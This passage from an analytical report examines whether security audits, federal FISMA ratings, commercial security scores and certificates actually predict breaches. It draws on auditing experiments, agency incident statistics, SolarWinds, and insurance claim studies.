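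Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. The repeat readings would also have clustered there if plants had been aiming just below the limit to save money, so auditors seem to have been making up numbers that would attract no attention.

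The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

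Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so this is another case of effort following the score, though here the effort reduced pollution.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. For instance, if auditors were paid more but not re-checked, they could still take side payments from the plant. They also warn that the results may not hold in other sectors. Security differs in that much of an audit is judgement, whereas a second team can measure an emission reading again. But a second team can repeat many of the checks in a security audit, such as whether a sample of laptops has the latest updates.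 For those checks, the Gujarat results are a good reason to prefer an auditor whom the graded organisation neither chose nor pays.

### What a failed attack can prove

Even an honest auditor can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Herley draws a less obvious conclusion from this about lists of required controls.

No observation can refute the claim that a control is necessary for security, because that would require finding a system that is secure without the control, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. So even though Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, his experience doesn't disprove a rule that passwords must be longer. A claim that a set of controls is sufficient is easier to test, since a single successful attack refutes it.

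Requirements therefore pile up, because new attacks justify adding controls but no evidence justifies removing them. In Herley's example, a user with 100 accounts who follows the advice to have a different strong password for each would have to remember the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that researchers refine security claims through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientists should refine their theories. A grading scheme could do this by revising its criteria whenever a well-graded organisation suffers a breach, which would be sensible but would mostly add requirements.

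Herley extends the argument to the more modest claim that a control improves security. If organisations with and without the control suffer equal harm, its supporters can say that attackers found another way in, that the attack is too rare to show up in the data, or that the control is a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference unless the ship sinks. Any of these may be true. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because supporters can say that any attacker who failed wasn't motivated enough.

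The argument is much weaker when a claim specifies an attacker, a budget and a period. Consider the claim that four skilled testers with $200,000 and 90 days have less than a 10% chance of reaching a company's customer records. Repeated attacks under these conditions can provide evidence for or against this claim. If the testers' real chance were 10% or more, they would fail 29 times in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), so 29 failures in 29 attempts would be good evidence for the claim. Supporting a limit of 1% in the same way would require 299 failures in 299 attempts.

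No company will pay for 29 such tests of itself. But a grade covers many organisations, so testers could choose 29 at random from those with the top grade and attack each one once. The same arithmetic would then apply to the average risk across all organisations with that grade. This would still be expensive, but Herley's argument doesn't rule it out.

Schechter suggests another way to test a claim about a budget. A developer offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. If the reward is $50,000, the cost to break is then probably at least that much, because anyone who could find a flaw for less would profit by reporting it. The method suits software on sale better than whole organisations, which intruders can also enter through staff and suppliers. It also gives little evidence about whether the software would resist a government willing to pay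 ten times the reward.

That limitation also applies to tests by hired attackers, and it is the part of Herley's argument that still holds. Passing any number of tests provides little evidence about how an organisation would withstand attackers who are much stronger than the testers. The results also go out of date as the organisation changes its systems and attackers learn new techniques.

### When a grade should work

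In theory, a grade is most trustworthy when the attacks are common and the attackers are opportunists. Common attacks produce enough incidents for researchers to find out which controls make a difference, so a scheme can add requirements that help and drop those that don't. An opportunist who tries the same trick on thousands of organisations doesn't search each one for a forgotten server, so better average security across an organisation's systems means fewer intrusions. The attacker also gives up on organisations that take more effort to break into than they are worth. The assessor still has to verify that controls work in daily operation, or organisations can earn the grade with documents alone.

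The outcome of an attack is much harder to predict when a patient intruder wants something that only one organisation has. An assessor would first have to find the weak route into that organisation, and a list of controls is poorly suited to finding it.

If this theory is right, any grade should predict infections with common malware better than it predicts targeted theft. A compulsory grade based on re-checked controls should predict both better than a certificate from an auditor the organisation chose and paid.

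## Statistical evidence from federal agencies

Federal agencies seem well suited to testing whether grades predict common malware better than espionage, because they have both yearly ratings and yearly counts of security incidents. Only one published study appears to have compared the ratings with the counts. Its results give the ratings some support, but many of the incidents it counts have little to do with intruders.

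### A study of 24 agencies

*Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) mainly examined whether old computer systems make an agency less secure. It found that when the share of an agency's technology budget that went to new systems over the previous five years rose by one percentage point, the agency's incidents fell by about 5%. This result contradicts "security by antiquity", the belief among some practitioners that few hackers understand a decades-old mainframe well enough to attack it.

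The study also used inspectors' scores to examine a second question, whether good management can make up for old systems. In fiscal years 2012 through 2015, inspectors general scored their agencies on a scale of 0 to 100 across ten areas, such as remote access and security training. The scores averaged 74 and ranged from 19 to 99. They preceded today's maturity levels, so the study tests a similar grade but not the current one. It has 91 observations with a score, each covering one agency in one year, from 23 of the 24 large agencies.

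The outcome is the logarithm of the number of incidents an agency reported, so a coefficient of -0.008 means that each extra point is associated with about 0.8% fewer reported incidents. The model includes a separate baseline for each agency and each year (fixed effects) and controls for budget, staff numbers, security spending and other characteristics.

The table shows the published coefficients on the inspector's score. The last column gives the coefficients recalculated for an agency with average spending on new systems, as ranges because the published figures are rounded.

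| Type of incident | Coefficient on score (standard error) | Effect per point at average spending on new systems |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | -0.008 (0.004) | -0.020 to +0.004 |
| Unauthorised access | -0.032 (0.002) | -0.021 to +0.003 |
| Phishing and other deception | -0.034 (0.008) | -0.046 to -0.022 |
| Lost or stolen equipment | -0.055 (0.004) | -0.044 to -0.020 |
| Malicious code | -0.028 (0.013) | -0.040 to -0.016 |
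| Policy violations | +0.006 (0.003) | -0.006 to +0.018 |
| Paper records | +0.009 (0.007) | -0.003 to +0.021 |
| Denial of service | -0.005 (0.003) | +0.006 to +0.030 |

The coefficient for all incidents is only weakly significant (p below 0.1). Several of the others look much stronger, but they are easy to misread, because the model also contains the score multiplied by the percentage spent on new systems. The effect of one extra point is therefore:

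coefficient on score + (interaction coefficient × percentage spent on new systems)

The published coefficient alone seems to describe an agency that spends nothing on new systems, but the sample contains no such agency. The share spent on new systems ranges from 5.3% to 55.1%, with an average of 22.8%. At that average, the effect for unauthorised access is -0.032 + 0.001 × 22.8, or about -0.009. Ten extra points would then go with 9% fewer incidents, compared with 27% fewer using the published coefficient alone.

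Even the sign of that effect is unsure. An interaction coefficient printed as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which puts the effect between -0.021 and +0.003. (All this assumes that Pang and Tanriverdi did not first subtract the averages from their variables. It looks as if they didn't, because the coefficient on new systems changes a great deal once the interaction enters the model. For lost equipment it goes from +0.017 to -0.100.)

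The estimates for malicious code and phishing are negative regardless of rounding. At average spending, ten extra points are associated with 15 to 33% fewer malicious code incidents and 20 to 37% fewer phishing incidents. These ranges reflect only the rounding and do not include statistical uncertainty. The result fits the theory that grades should predict common attacks such as these best.

Denial-of-service incidents, in which attackers flood a website until it stops working, show the opposite pattern. Pang and Tanriverdi read the interaction as a sign that well-governed agencies stop such attacks before they do harm, but their coefficients imply that, at average spending, a higher score goes with more of these incidents. Neither reading deserves much weight, because agencies reported only about four such incidents a year on average.

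Pang and Tanriverdi also used counts of personal information breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-governmental source that collects reports from the media, law enforcement and other online sources. In the regressions with 91 observations, the coefficient on the score is -0.015 for all breaches, -0.016 for intentional ones and 0.000 for accidental ones. At average spending on new systems, the coefficient for all breaches shrinks to about -0.006, and the sign of the coefficient for intentional breaches is again uncertain. Other regressions in the same tables also have a row for the score, but some of them cover years without scores, so the row labels seem to be misaligned. These breaches are rare. The study's summary statistics imply 37 breaches, 21 of them intentional, across 106 observations.

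Pang and Tanriverdi (2022) published the final version in the Journal of Strategic Information Systems as *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks*. The effect of new systems is slightly larger in its abstract, at 5.6% fewer incidents per percentage point, up from 5%. The 2017 abstract also listed effective governance and controls, which the inspectors' scores measure, as protection against the risks of old systems. The final abstract mentions neither governance nor the scores. This omission doesn't show that the result disappeared, but it is a reason to treat the 2017 coefficients as provisional.

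### Comparing an agency with itself

The model gives each agency its own baseline, so it measures whether an agency reports fewer incidents than usual in years when its score is higher than usual. This controls for all lasting differences between agencies, such as the State Department attracting more spies than the Small Business Administration. Such differences are a problem in most studies of breaches.

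The same step removes the comparison that most users of grades care about. Someone deciding which of two agencies should hold a sensitive database needs to know whether the better-graded one is harder to break into, but the study never compares one agency's level of incidents with another's. It could therefore find a strong effect within agencies even if the best-graded agency were the easiest to break into. It could also find no effect if grades ranked the agencies perfectly but hardly changed over four years.

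The analysis also does not test whether scores predict later incidents. It seems to pair each year's incidents with the same year's score, and an inspector who knows that the agency has had a bad year may mark it down. Pang and Tanriverdi argue that incidents are unlikely to have influenced their main variables, since an incident in 2014 cannot change what an agency spent on new systems in the previous five years. This is a good argument about spending, but it does not apply to the inspector's score. Using the previous year's scores would have been better, although with only four years of data, about a quarter of the observations would have been lost.

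The standard errors may also be too small. Pang and Tanriverdi use a method that allows for events affecting many agencies at once. This makes sense for a single government, but the method needs data covering many years. They estimate about 40 quantities, including the baselines, from 91 observations. The standard error on the unauthorised-access coefficient is 0.002, which is remarkably small for so little data.

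The results for one control variable, security spending, suggest how unstable such estimates can be. In the main model, agencies that spend more on security have more incidents, as in the naive comparisons that Woods and Böhme warn about. When Pang and Tanriverdi repeat the analysis with a model designed for counts, more spending goes with fewer incidents. Their finding about new systems holds up in that check, but they did not include the inspectors' scores in it.

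The scores also explain little of the total. Without them, the model accounts for 32.3% of the variation in incidents within agencies. With the scores and the interaction it accounts for 33.0%. The largest gain is for lost or stolen equipment, from 30.1% to 41.6%. (The two samples differ by five observations, so these comparisons are approximate.)

### What agencies count as an incident

A missing laptop is a real security problem, but it is not what most people mean by an intrusion. The agencies in the study reported 1,964 incidents a year on average, which break down roughly as follows:

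| Type of incident | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|
| Paper records that staff exposed or may have mishandled | 30% |
| Policy violations, such as sending personal data without encryption | 22% |
| Lost, stolen or confiscated equipment | 19% |
| Malicious code | 17% |
| Phishing and other deception | 8% |
| Everything else | 3% |

The first three rows make up 71% of the total. Even "unauthorised access", the category that sounds closest to breaking in, consists mostly of equipment (67%) and phishing (29%). The strong published coefficient for that category therefore largely reflects lost laptops and phones. An agency with better procedures would plausibly lose fewer of them, but this is weak evidence about how well it resists an attacker.

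These counts, like other breach records, rise when detection improves. An inspector may raise an agency's score for new monitoring software in the same year that the software starts to find more infections, which would make the scores look less useful than they are. Inspectors may also lower an agency's score after a year with many infections, which would make the scores look more useful than they are. The study cannot show which effect is larger.

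The definition of an incident has also changed. In fiscal 2016 OMB stopped requiring agencies to report incidents that had no impact on their operations, and the total dropped from 77,183 to 30,899 in a single year. Comparing totals from before and after the change would therefore show a 60% improvement that came from a reporting rule. Pang and Tanriverdi, who cite a 1,121% rise in reported incidents between 2006 and 2014 as a sign of growing danger, avoided this problem by ending their analysis at 2015. They could not start before 2012 because the earlier reports have no counts for individual agencies.

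Since the change, agencies have reported between about 28,000 and 36,000 incidents a year, though official figures do not always agree. ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA Report Shows Increase in Cyber Incident Reports in FY 2023* gives a total of 32,211 for fiscal 2023, up 9.9%. That implies about 29,300 incidents in fiscal 2022, but GAO gives 30,659, which would make the increase 5.1%.

The newer counts still consist mostly of minor events. For fiscal 2021, OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report to Congress* classes about 91% of incidents as "baseline", which the government's severity scale defines as unsubstantiated or inconsequential. Only 17 of 32,543 incidents reached medium severity or higher, although another 2,384 had no severity score. Agencies recorded the method of attack as "other" or "unknown" in about 45% of cases. Reported phishing fell by 31%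 that year while the unknown group grew by 47%, so the drop could reflect less phishing or less careful labelling.

Restricting the count to major incidents does not solve the problem. GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) describes the six major incidents that agencies reported for fiscal 2020. In one, at the Justice Department, someone stole personal data on about 387,000 current and former prisoners. The other five were mistakes in handling or storing data. In one of these, a Defense Department analyst sent a Navy employee the wrong file, which contained personal data on about 300,000 people.

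An agency's size can also create a correlation between ratings and incidents. In fiscal 2021 the 24 largest agencies reported 96% of all incidents. Inspectors rated five of the 23 large civilian agencies effective, compared with about four in five of the smaller agencies. A comparison of incident counts across the whole government would therefore show far fewer incidents at agencies with good ratings, even if the ratings were unrelated to security. It is fairer to compare the large agencies with one another, and to look at specific intrusions instead of totals.

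### SolarWinds and the fiscal 2020 ratings

The SolarWinds compromise is the best-known intrusion of this kind. Many agencies used the company's Orion software to monitor their networks. According to GAO, the hackers began inserting hidden code in February 2020 into a file that was later included in Orion updates, and nearly 18,000 customers received an infected update. The hackers then picked a smaller number of valuable targets from these customers to spy on. The US government identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

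According to OMB, five agencies reported major incidents as a result: the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and NASA. GAO also lists the Energy Department among the agencies affected.

This list is best compared with the ratings for fiscal 2020, which ended more than two months before anyone discovered the compromise. Inspectors rated seven of the 23 large civilian agencies effective that year and 16 not effective. The table shows each possible split of the five agencies between the two groups, and how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the ratings.

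| Effective agencies among the five | Share of effective agencies with a major incident | Share of other agencies with a major incident | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 7 | 5 of 16 (31%) | 13% |
| One | 1 of 7 (14%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 51% |
| Two | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 86% |

The first row shows the most favorable possible result for the ratings, which would still occur 13% of the time if they had no predictive value. Adding the Energy Department would lower that figure only to 8%. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so this comparison cannot show that the ratings predict resistance to intrusion, whatever the actual division was.

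None of the five large agencies that inspectors rated effective for fiscal 2021 is on OMB's list, but this is weak evidence that the ratings predict resistance to intrusion. Inspectors gave the ratings after the compromise had become public and may have taken it into account. The five effective agencies were the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the foreign aid agency USAID. None of them is a cabinet department, whereas four of the five agencies on OMB's list are, and the SVR may have been more interested in departments such as the Treasury.

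Being on the list also depended on factors that ratings barely measure. An agency that did not use Orion could not receive the infected update, however weak its defences were. Among agencies that did, installing updates promptly, which an assessor would normally count in an agency's favour, let the hackers in sooner. The inspectors' metrics had no separate domain for supplier risks until fiscal 2021, so the 2020 assessment largely omitted the route the SVR took.

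OMB's own risk assessments did no better at flagging the danger. For fiscal 2020, they placed 73 agencies in the best category and none in the worst, while the compromise was already under way. A good rating therefore offered little assurance against an attacker of this kind, though it would be harsh to blame the assessors for missing an operation that no one else in the government had noticed.

### The fiscal 2022 ratings and the incidents of 2023

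A second comparison uses ratings that clearly predate the incidents. GAO lists three noteworthy incidents from fiscal 2023, which affected four large agencies. The table shows these incidents alongside the inspectors' ratings of the agencies for fiscal 2022. Each average is the mean of an agency's maturity levels for the five functions that inspectors assessed at the time.

| Agency | Incident in 2023 | Average level, fiscal 2022 | Rating, fiscal 2022 |
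|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Ransomware on a US Marshals system (February) | 3.8 | Effective |
| Energy | Russian-linked hackers exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit (May) | 3.2 | Not effective |
| State | China-based hackers read emails through a flaw in Microsoft's cloud service (June) | 2.6 | Not effective |
| Commerce | Same intrusion as at State | 2.4 | Not effective |

One of the eight agencies rated effective had an incident (13%), compared with three of the 15 others (20%). The difference is in the expected direction, but chance would produce a split at least this favourable 57% of the time.

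The maturity levels contain more information than the verdicts, so they might be better predictors. The four affected agencies averaged 3.0 and the other 19 averaged 3.2. A model that predicted more risk for agencies with lower levels would have a C-statistic of 0.59, not much better than chance (0.5). With only four affected agencies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 (worse than chance) to about 0.9 (excellent).

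The incidents are also an imperfect test of the four agencies. The attackers exploited the same weakness in Microsoft's service at State and Commerce, so the two cases are one attack, and the agencies' own controls may have made little difference. The US Marshals system belongs to one branch of a large department, which can have a fair overall rating despite one weak system. GAO chose these incidents as noteworthy examples, so they are not a complete count.

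The three major incidents of fiscal 2022 happened at the Departments of Agriculture, Education and the Treasury, all of which inspectors had rated not effective for fiscal 2021. Across the two years checked, there was one incident among 13 effective ratings (8%) and six among 33 others (18%). If the ratings had no predictive value, a difference at least this large in their favour would still occur about a third of the time. The Agriculture incident was a failure in the department's own procedures that exposed the data of 69,708 people. At Education, someone exploited a flaw in a loan website that a contractor ran, yet the inspector general raised the department's rating to effective that same year.

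### How many agencies a real test would need

Suppose a good rating halves the yearly risk of a serious intrusion, from 20% to 10%. A study would need about 200 yearly observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. Collecting that many from the 23 large civilian agencies would take 17 years, even if half of them were rated effective and each year were independent of the last. In fact, fewer than half are rated effective, and an agency's rating tends to stay the same for years. The rules for rating agencies and for reporting incidents would probably also change several times in 17 years, as they have since 2012.

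Including smaller agencies would enlarge the sample, but most report too few incidents to add much information. A more practical improvement would be to count each agency's incidents by severity and type and compare the counts with its rating from the previous year. This would keep lost phones and paper files out of the outcome measure, but serious intrusions would still be too rare to give a quick answer.

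No other published study seems to link inspectors' ratings to later incidents at federal agencies, and none seems to test the five maturity levels that inspectors use today. The remaining evidence is mostly opinion. When GAO asked the officials in charge of technology and security at all 24 large agencies, those at 14 said FISMA had greatly improved their security programmes, and those at the other 10 said it had moderately improved them. These officials know their programmes better than anyone, but they have a stake in the answer because inspectors grade their work.

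## Statistical evidence on commercial ratings, certificates and insurance questionnaires

Commercial data ease the shortage of cases that makes federal ratings hard to test. SecurityScorecard, a US ratings company, grades more than 12 million organisations, and insurers know which of their customers have made a claim. The results mostly favour the ratings. But the largest studies come from companies that sell ratings or insurance, and few control for an organisation's size, which also affects how often attackers get in.

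### How an outside-in rating is computed

In *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*, Sohval (2024), a vice-president at SecurityScorecard, describes how the company arrives at its grades. It scans the public internet for exposed services and outdated software, listens for traffic from infected computers and takes in data from about 40 outside sources. It then works out which organisation each internet address belongs to. Addresses can be reassigned within hours, so some findings end up on the wrong organisation's record. Sohval gives the error rate for web domains as below 5% in one place and below 1% in another.

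Next, SecurityScorecard counts each type of flaw and compares the count with the average for organisations with a similar number of internet addresses. A value of 0 means no flaws of that type, and 1 means an average number. In one example, an organisation has three misconfigured name servers. Only 12% of organisations its size have any, and those have two on average, so the average for the whole group is 0.24 and the organisation's value is well above 1. SecurityScorecard multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and rescales the total to a score from 0 to 100. A score of 90 or more gets an A, and a score below 60 gets an F.

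SecurityScorecard derives its weights from past breaches, so a flaw counts for more if it is more common among organisations that were breached. *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores* (Sohval, 2022) describes an earlier version of the score, which also gave extra weight to an organisation's worst areas to account for weak links. The current version is a plain weighted sum.

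Breaches also affect the ratings directly. SecurityScorecard cuts an organisation's score by 10% when it discloses a breach, and the penalty fades over 30 days. It also counts an appearance on a ransomware gang's list of victims as a high-risk finding. Its competitor Bitsight also includes past breaches in its ratings. As with the inspectors' ratings, a fair test has to use ratings from before the breach.

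### The claim that an F is 13.8 times as risky as an A

SecurityScorecard (2024) announced that organisations with an F are 13.8 times more susceptible to breaches than those with an A. The figure comes from Sohval's (2024) *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*. He collected 16,583 publicly disclosed breaches from 2019 to mid-2023, excluding stolen laptops, thefts by employees and accidental disclosures, so his data reflect intrusion much more closely than the federal incident counts do. He compared these with 16,583 organisations that had no known breach and similar numbers of internet addresses. He then measured how strongly each of more than 200 types of finding was associated with breaches, weighted the findings accordingly and recalculated every organisation's grade.

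So nobody could have seen these grades before the breaches happened. A customer who looked up a supplier in 2020 would have got a score with different weights. Sohval also doesn't describe any test on breaches left out of the tuning. A score fitted to a set of breaches will match those breaches better than it matches new ones, because some findings will be more common among the victims by chance and the tuning will give them weight.

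A rough calculation suggests how large this effect could be. Suppose all 200 findings were useless and unrelated to one another. With 400 organisations, half of them breached, weights set this way would produce a C-statistic of about 0.84 on the same data, although the score would do no better than chance on new cases. With 33,000 organisations, the C-statistic would be about 0.54. Chance alone therefore probably explains little of the 13.8, and there are better reasons to doubt that figure.

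One problem is the timing of the scores. Sohval places each breach 90 days before the midpoint of the dates that the victim reported, and averages the victim's scores from four weeks before that point to four weeks after it. If a break-in started and ended on the same day, this window closes 62 days before the attack. But if the intruders were inside for more than about four months (124 days), the window overlaps with the intrusion, and if they stayed for more than about eight months (236 days), the whole window falls within the intrusion. Their activity could already be lowering the score by then, in which case the grade would partly reflect the breach instead of predicting it.

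The choice of comparison group may also have skewed the result. The organisations without a breach all came from a pool of companies that other SecurityScorecard users follow, typically as suppliers, while the description of the breached group contains no such restriction. Companies whose customers watch their grade have a reason to keep it high. If the unbreached group included more of these companies, it would have better grades for a reason unrelated to breaches.

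The company's 2022 paper covered 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches between 2017 and 2019. With weights chosen by experts, an F carried 5.6 times the risk of an A. Tuning the weights on those same breaches raised the ratio to 7.7. In the 2024 paper, Sohval describes the new ratio of 13.8 as a 79% improvement on the previous method, which implies that the previous method scored 7.7. This is good evidence that the tuning still worked on later breaches if he got 7.7 by applying the old weights to the new data, but not if he copied it from the 2022 paper. The text doesn't make clear which he did.

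### The absolute risk behind the ratio

The 2022 figures imply that about 0.75% of organisations had a recorded breach each year (2,228 / 99,076 / 3). The table turns this into a risk for each grade. The share of organisations with each grade is invented, and the risk rises in equal steps from A to F, as in the straight line Sohval fitted to his results.

| Grade | Share of organisations (assumed) | Yearly risk if F is 7.7 times A | Yearly risk if F is 13.8 times A |
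|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| B | 30% | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| C | 20% | 0.97% | 1.01% |
| D | 10% | 1.35% | 1.45% |
| F | 10% | 1.73% | 1.89% |

In both columns, about 98% of organisations with an F have no recorded breach during the year, and about three quarters of all breaches happen to organisations with better grades. The breach risk for organisations with an F is nearly the same in both columns. The ratios differ mostly because of the risk for organisations with an A, which is tiny in both.

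The same ratio can also mean very different risks. Bitsight advertises that companies rated 400 or lower were five times more likely to have a publicly disclosed breach than those rated 700 or higher. Its sample had 2,671 breaches among 27,458 companies in two years, or about 4.9% a year, more than six times the rate in SecurityScorecard's sample. An insurer can't set a premium from either company's ratio without knowing the base rate for its own customers.

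The figure of 13.8 may not be a ratio of real-world risks. Sohval divides the share of F organisations that had a breach by the share of A organisations that did, and he may have used either of two groups the paper mentions. If he used the full list of over 500,000 followed companies, the real ratio would be close to 13.8. If he used the matched sample, where half of all organisations had a breach, then at least half of those with an F did, because F is the worst grade. The ratio in a population where breaches are rare would then be 26 or more.

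### Tests on insurance claims

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan ran a cleaner test of Bitsight's ratings, reported in *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*. Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organisations, but only about 12,000 of them had bought cyber insurance through the broker. These clients provided almost 16,000 company-years of data between 2018 and 2021, and in 2.35% of those company-years the client notified its insurer of a malicious attack. That is about 375 incidents, so the study is much smaller than one might assume from the 365,000 organisations rated.

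The broker used the rating from the beginning of each year and did not show Bitsight its claims data, so Bitsight had no opportunity to tune its ratings to these incidents. The risk still rose as the rating fell:

| Bitsight rating | Risk compared with 750 or higher |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

The best-rated companies presumably had no more than the average risk of 2.35%, which would put the worst-rated at 11% a year or less. This result is more convincing than the 13.8 figure, mainly because the ratings came first. But Bitsight had a commercial interest in the result, and the published method mentions no adjustment for the client's size or industry.

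Four of the rating's components correlated more strongly with incidents than the overall rating did, and the strongest was how quickly a company installs security updates. The paper explains that the rating gave these components too little weight, and says that Bitsight planned to use the study to revise its algorithm. That is sensible, but Bitsight would need new claims data to validate the revised rating.

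The broker's similar study with SecurityScorecard, *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, covers about 12,000 entities. The incidents date from 2019 to 2021 and this time include accidents and events that might lead to a claim. The study lists seven scores that predicted incidents, headed by the score for whether browsers and operating systems were up to date. The overall grade is not among them, and is a leading predictor only for arts and entertainment companies. The ratings went back to 2018, but the method section does not give the length of time between a rating and an incident.

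The two ratings companies also disagree about which flaws matter. In Sohval's breach data, the findings most closely associated with breaches concerned weak encryption of web traffic. In Marsh McLennan's claims data, encryption settings had only a weak association with incidents, although Bitsight had earlier found a stronger one with ransomware. Slow updating, too, had a stronger association with ransomware in Bitsight's earlier research than with incidents in general here. This fits the theory that ratings predict opportunistic attacks best, since ransomware gangs often take whatever target is easy. (The paper leaves the cause open.)

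IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) compared listed companies' Bitsight ratings with breaches in the following month. IHS Markit, a financial data firm and commercial partner of Bitsight, turned the ratings into signals for choosing stocks. It measured each rating against the industry median, which removes some of the differences between industries. The relationship between ratings and breaches was most consistent in North America, which had by far the most breaches. In developed Europe, breach frequency was 0.27% in the worst-rated group, 0.34% in the next group and 0.26% in the best-rated group, which had only one breach.

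### Academic forecasts

Academic researchers have reported much higher accuracy than the ratings companies claim. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues trained a program to recognise organisations that later appeared in reports of security incidents. The program used 258 measurements of organisations' networks taken from outside, such as misconfigured mail servers and the amount of spam the networks sent. It caught 90% of the victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Two of the seven authors worked at the company QuadMetrics.

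With a base rate of 2%, these error rates would mean that 16% of flagged organisations have an incident, compared with 0.2% of the rest. That is a ratio of almost 70. (The program's overall accuracy of 90% is a less useful figure. At this base rate, someone who predicted that nothing would ever happen would be right 98% of the time.)

The misconfiguration measurements date from before August 2013 and the incidents from after, so this part of the forecast was fixed in advance. The ratio is still hard to apply to ratings. The incidents include at least 104 denial-of-service attacks, which need no break-in, and 113 defaced websites. Liu and colleagues also had to match every victim to a network. For example, they assigned the defacement of the Mansfield, Ohio, city website to Linode, which hosted the site. Large hosting companies' networks contain many misconfigured customer machines, so the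 program may partly have learned to recognise hosting companies. Excluding such cases would have left too few incidents to study, and the researchers did remove duplicates so that the biggest hosts would not dominate.

Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues (2024), in *STRisk*, reached a C-statistic above 98% by adding signals from Twitter, such as how widely an organisation's tweets spread, to technical measurements that alone gave about 86 to 88%. They studied 795 hacking incidents between 2016 and 2019 and about four times as many organisations without one, drawn at random from a register of internet addresses. Many organisations in such a register are obscure, while those with publicly reported breaches tend to be well known, so fame on Twitter would separate the two groups even if it had no bearing on security. The breach itself could also cause a surge in tweets. They also relabelled some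 supposed non-victims as probable victims of unreported breaches. Unreported breaches are a real problem, but relabelling can inflate a model's measured accuracy if the model is also tested on the corrected labels.

Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, still quote the ratings companies' own ratios and describe the validity of the ratings as debated. They cite an earlier comparison by Keskin and colleagues, which found that ratings companies disagreed substantially about the same organisations, so their ratings can't all be accurate measures of the same thing.

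Using 5,188 assessments from a commercial platform, Hanad and colleagues also show that fewer security checks tend to apply to organisations with low scores. For example, an organisation that doesn't use a certain mail protection can't be tested on how well that protection is configured. The worst grades may therefore be based on the least evidence, which is a problem because suppliers lose contracts over those grades.

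A rating may also become less accurate as organisations respond to it. Sohval compares his findings to speeding tickets, which help a car insurer to recognise careless drivers even if speeding did not cause a particular accident. Similarly, outdated encryption on a website may be a sign of careless management, but an organisation could fix it in an afternoon and remain just as careless. SecurityScorecard gives its users a planning tool that proposes ways to improve a score. If many of them use it to find the easiest repairs, such signs will become less informative.

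### Certificates

Cyber Essentials is a certificate backed by the British government that covers five basic controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. An outside assessor reviews the organisation's self-assessment and, for Cyber Essentials Plus, also tests its systems. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

That is a very large effect, but how much of it is due to the certificate depends on who the other organisations are. Small British organisations can get cyber insurance with the certificate at no extra cost, so certified policyholders are probably smaller than the average buyer of cyber insurance. In the second Marsh McLennan study, 1.6% of clients with revenues below $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those above $1 billion. In the extreme case, if every certified organisation were in the first group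 and every uncertified one in the second, the certified organisations would have 84% fewer incidents even if the certificate did nothing. Some firms may also never claim because they forget that they have the free insurance.

The certificate may still be useful. Its five controls address common attacks, and a list of controls should in theory work best against those. A fair comparison would match certified and uncertified customers of the same insurer by size, industry and cover. It would also report results for Plus separately, since only that version includes tests of the organisation's systems.

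ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is harder to test. The certificate covers an organisation's management system, within a scope the organisation defines. One company may certify all its operations and another a single data centre, so a study that only counted breaches at certified companies would treat the two alike. Selection bias may also run in the opposite direction from that in studies of Cyber Essentials. Companies often seek ISO 27001 because large customers demand it, and a company with large customers is probably a more attractive target, which would make the certificate look less effective than it is.

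The payment-card industry has a standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card data. Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it may seem, because investigators judged compliance after the breach, when they knew that something had gone wrong and had good reason to look for it.

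A strict enough examination would find almost any company non-compliant. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements and a typical company meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. On any given day, fewer than 2% of companies would meet all 200 (0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.018). Investigators would then find nearly every breached company non-compliant even if the standard had no effect on breaches. To test whether it has an effect, they would have to examine companies without a breach just as strictly. Customers also have only the certificate issued before a breach to rely on, and a verdict that can change after the breach does not show how well that certificate predicts breaches.

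### Insurance questionnaires

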